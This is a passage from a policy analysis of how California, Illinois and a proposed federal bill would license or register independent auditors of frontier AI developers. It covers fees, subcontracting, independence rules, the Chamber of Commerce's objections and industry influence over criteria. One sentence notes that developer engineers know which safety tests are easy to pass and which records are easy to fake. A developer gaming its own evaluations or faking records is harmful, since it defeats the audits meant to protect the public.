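On 1 January 2028 the firm could hold any form of recognition available in 2027, but none covers the whole Illinois audit. A Virginia licence is unlikely by then, because an agency would have only six months to write the rules and examine applicants. The firm could be a California IVO only if California's agency finished its criteria early, which the law allows.

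The firm could still gain California's designation before completing its first audit, because the Illinois Act sets no deadline for the report. It could start work in January, apply to California in the spring and sign its report in the autumn as a designated IVO. Illinois does not formally recognise the designation, but a court deciding whether the firm had "demonstrated competence" would probably give it some weight. Until then, the developer would be taking a risk, because the Act requires the firm a developer hires to be competent, and California might reject the application.

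An accounting firm would already have one form of recognition, its state licence, but would still need experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

### Small evaluators

Requirements for approval can exclude the small firms that know most about frontier models. California's schemes seem fairly unlikely to do this. AB 1405 caps the registration fee at the reasonable cost of running the register, and a firm of ten people could prepare the documents in a few days. SB 813 lets universities and nonprofits apply, and it lets an IVO use outside experts. The specialist audit firm BABL AI supported an earlier version of AB 1405, and its chief executive testified in favor of the bill. BABL AI could gain from official recognition, but its support suggests that it did not expect registration to be much of a burden.

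The federal licence would be harder to get, because an applicant's plan must cover a developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards across every kind of catastrophic risk, and few specialists could do all of that. The bill would let licensed firms subcontract parts of an audit. A large firm could hire SecureBio, for example, to assess biological risks, but would remain responsible for the whole report. SecureBio would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality for its part of the work. Small evaluators could therefore take part, but mostly as suppliers to large firms, which could decide how much of the evaluators' criticism reached the final report.

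The requirement to be independent of the AI industry could exclude both large and small firms. PwC resells OpenAI's products, Accenture helps companies adopt Claude, and some METR staff have strong social ties to developers' employees. The requirement might leave nobody to license if read strictly, but would be meaningless if read loosely. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and independence, and any barriers to entry, so Congress would at least learn if the rules had left too few firms.

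### Registration without a test of competence

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told a committee that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without such standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. At the same hearing, the Transparency Coalition's chief executive supported the bill as a good first step. He said registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts provide.

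The Chamber's criticism of the register's quality is fair. Registration shows only that a firm filled in the forms, so comparing it to audited accounts overstates what it proves. The law may even encourage this misunderstanding, because a firm must display its registration number on all advertising for covered audits, while the statement that California does not endorse registered auditors has to appear only on the agency's website. An investment adviser, by contrast, must put the equivalent warning in the brochure that mentions the registration.

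But these are weak grounds for having no register. Without one, California could not ban a dishonest auditor from covered audits, and the public would have no single place to compare firms' methods. Business groups also raised conflicting objections in different states. NetChoice objected that Illinois gave auditors no way to become recognised, while the Chamber objected when California began to create one. The two groups are separate and need not agree, but a legislature that accepted both arguments could not require audits until auditors could be recognised, and could not start recognising auditors until standards existed.

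California can add a competence test for registered auditors without passing another law, because AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards for them, including for competence. The agency could apply the relevant criteria it writes for IVOs to every registered firm that audits a frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's frontier AI law, concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

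### Influence of large firms and developers

Developers will help write the criteria for the firms that examine them. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers are useful because they know which tests are easy to pass and which records are easy to fake, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria. The working groups must also include AI safety experts, and the agency makes the final decision. It could limit the companies' influence further by publishing what each participant asked for.

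Large accounting firms have a different advantage because AB 1405 includes an exemption for licensed accountants. The exemption makes sense for independence, since accountants already follow detailed rules on it and would otherwise have to satisfy two sets. But it also appears to cover any competence standards the agency adds later. If the agency required every audit team to include someone who had evaluated a frontier model, METR would have to comply, while a Big Four firm could argue that following the AICPA's rules was enough. Those rules do require accountants to be competent for the work, but the Board of Accountancy would decide whether a firm had met them, and judging a test for biological weapons risk is far outside the board's usual work.
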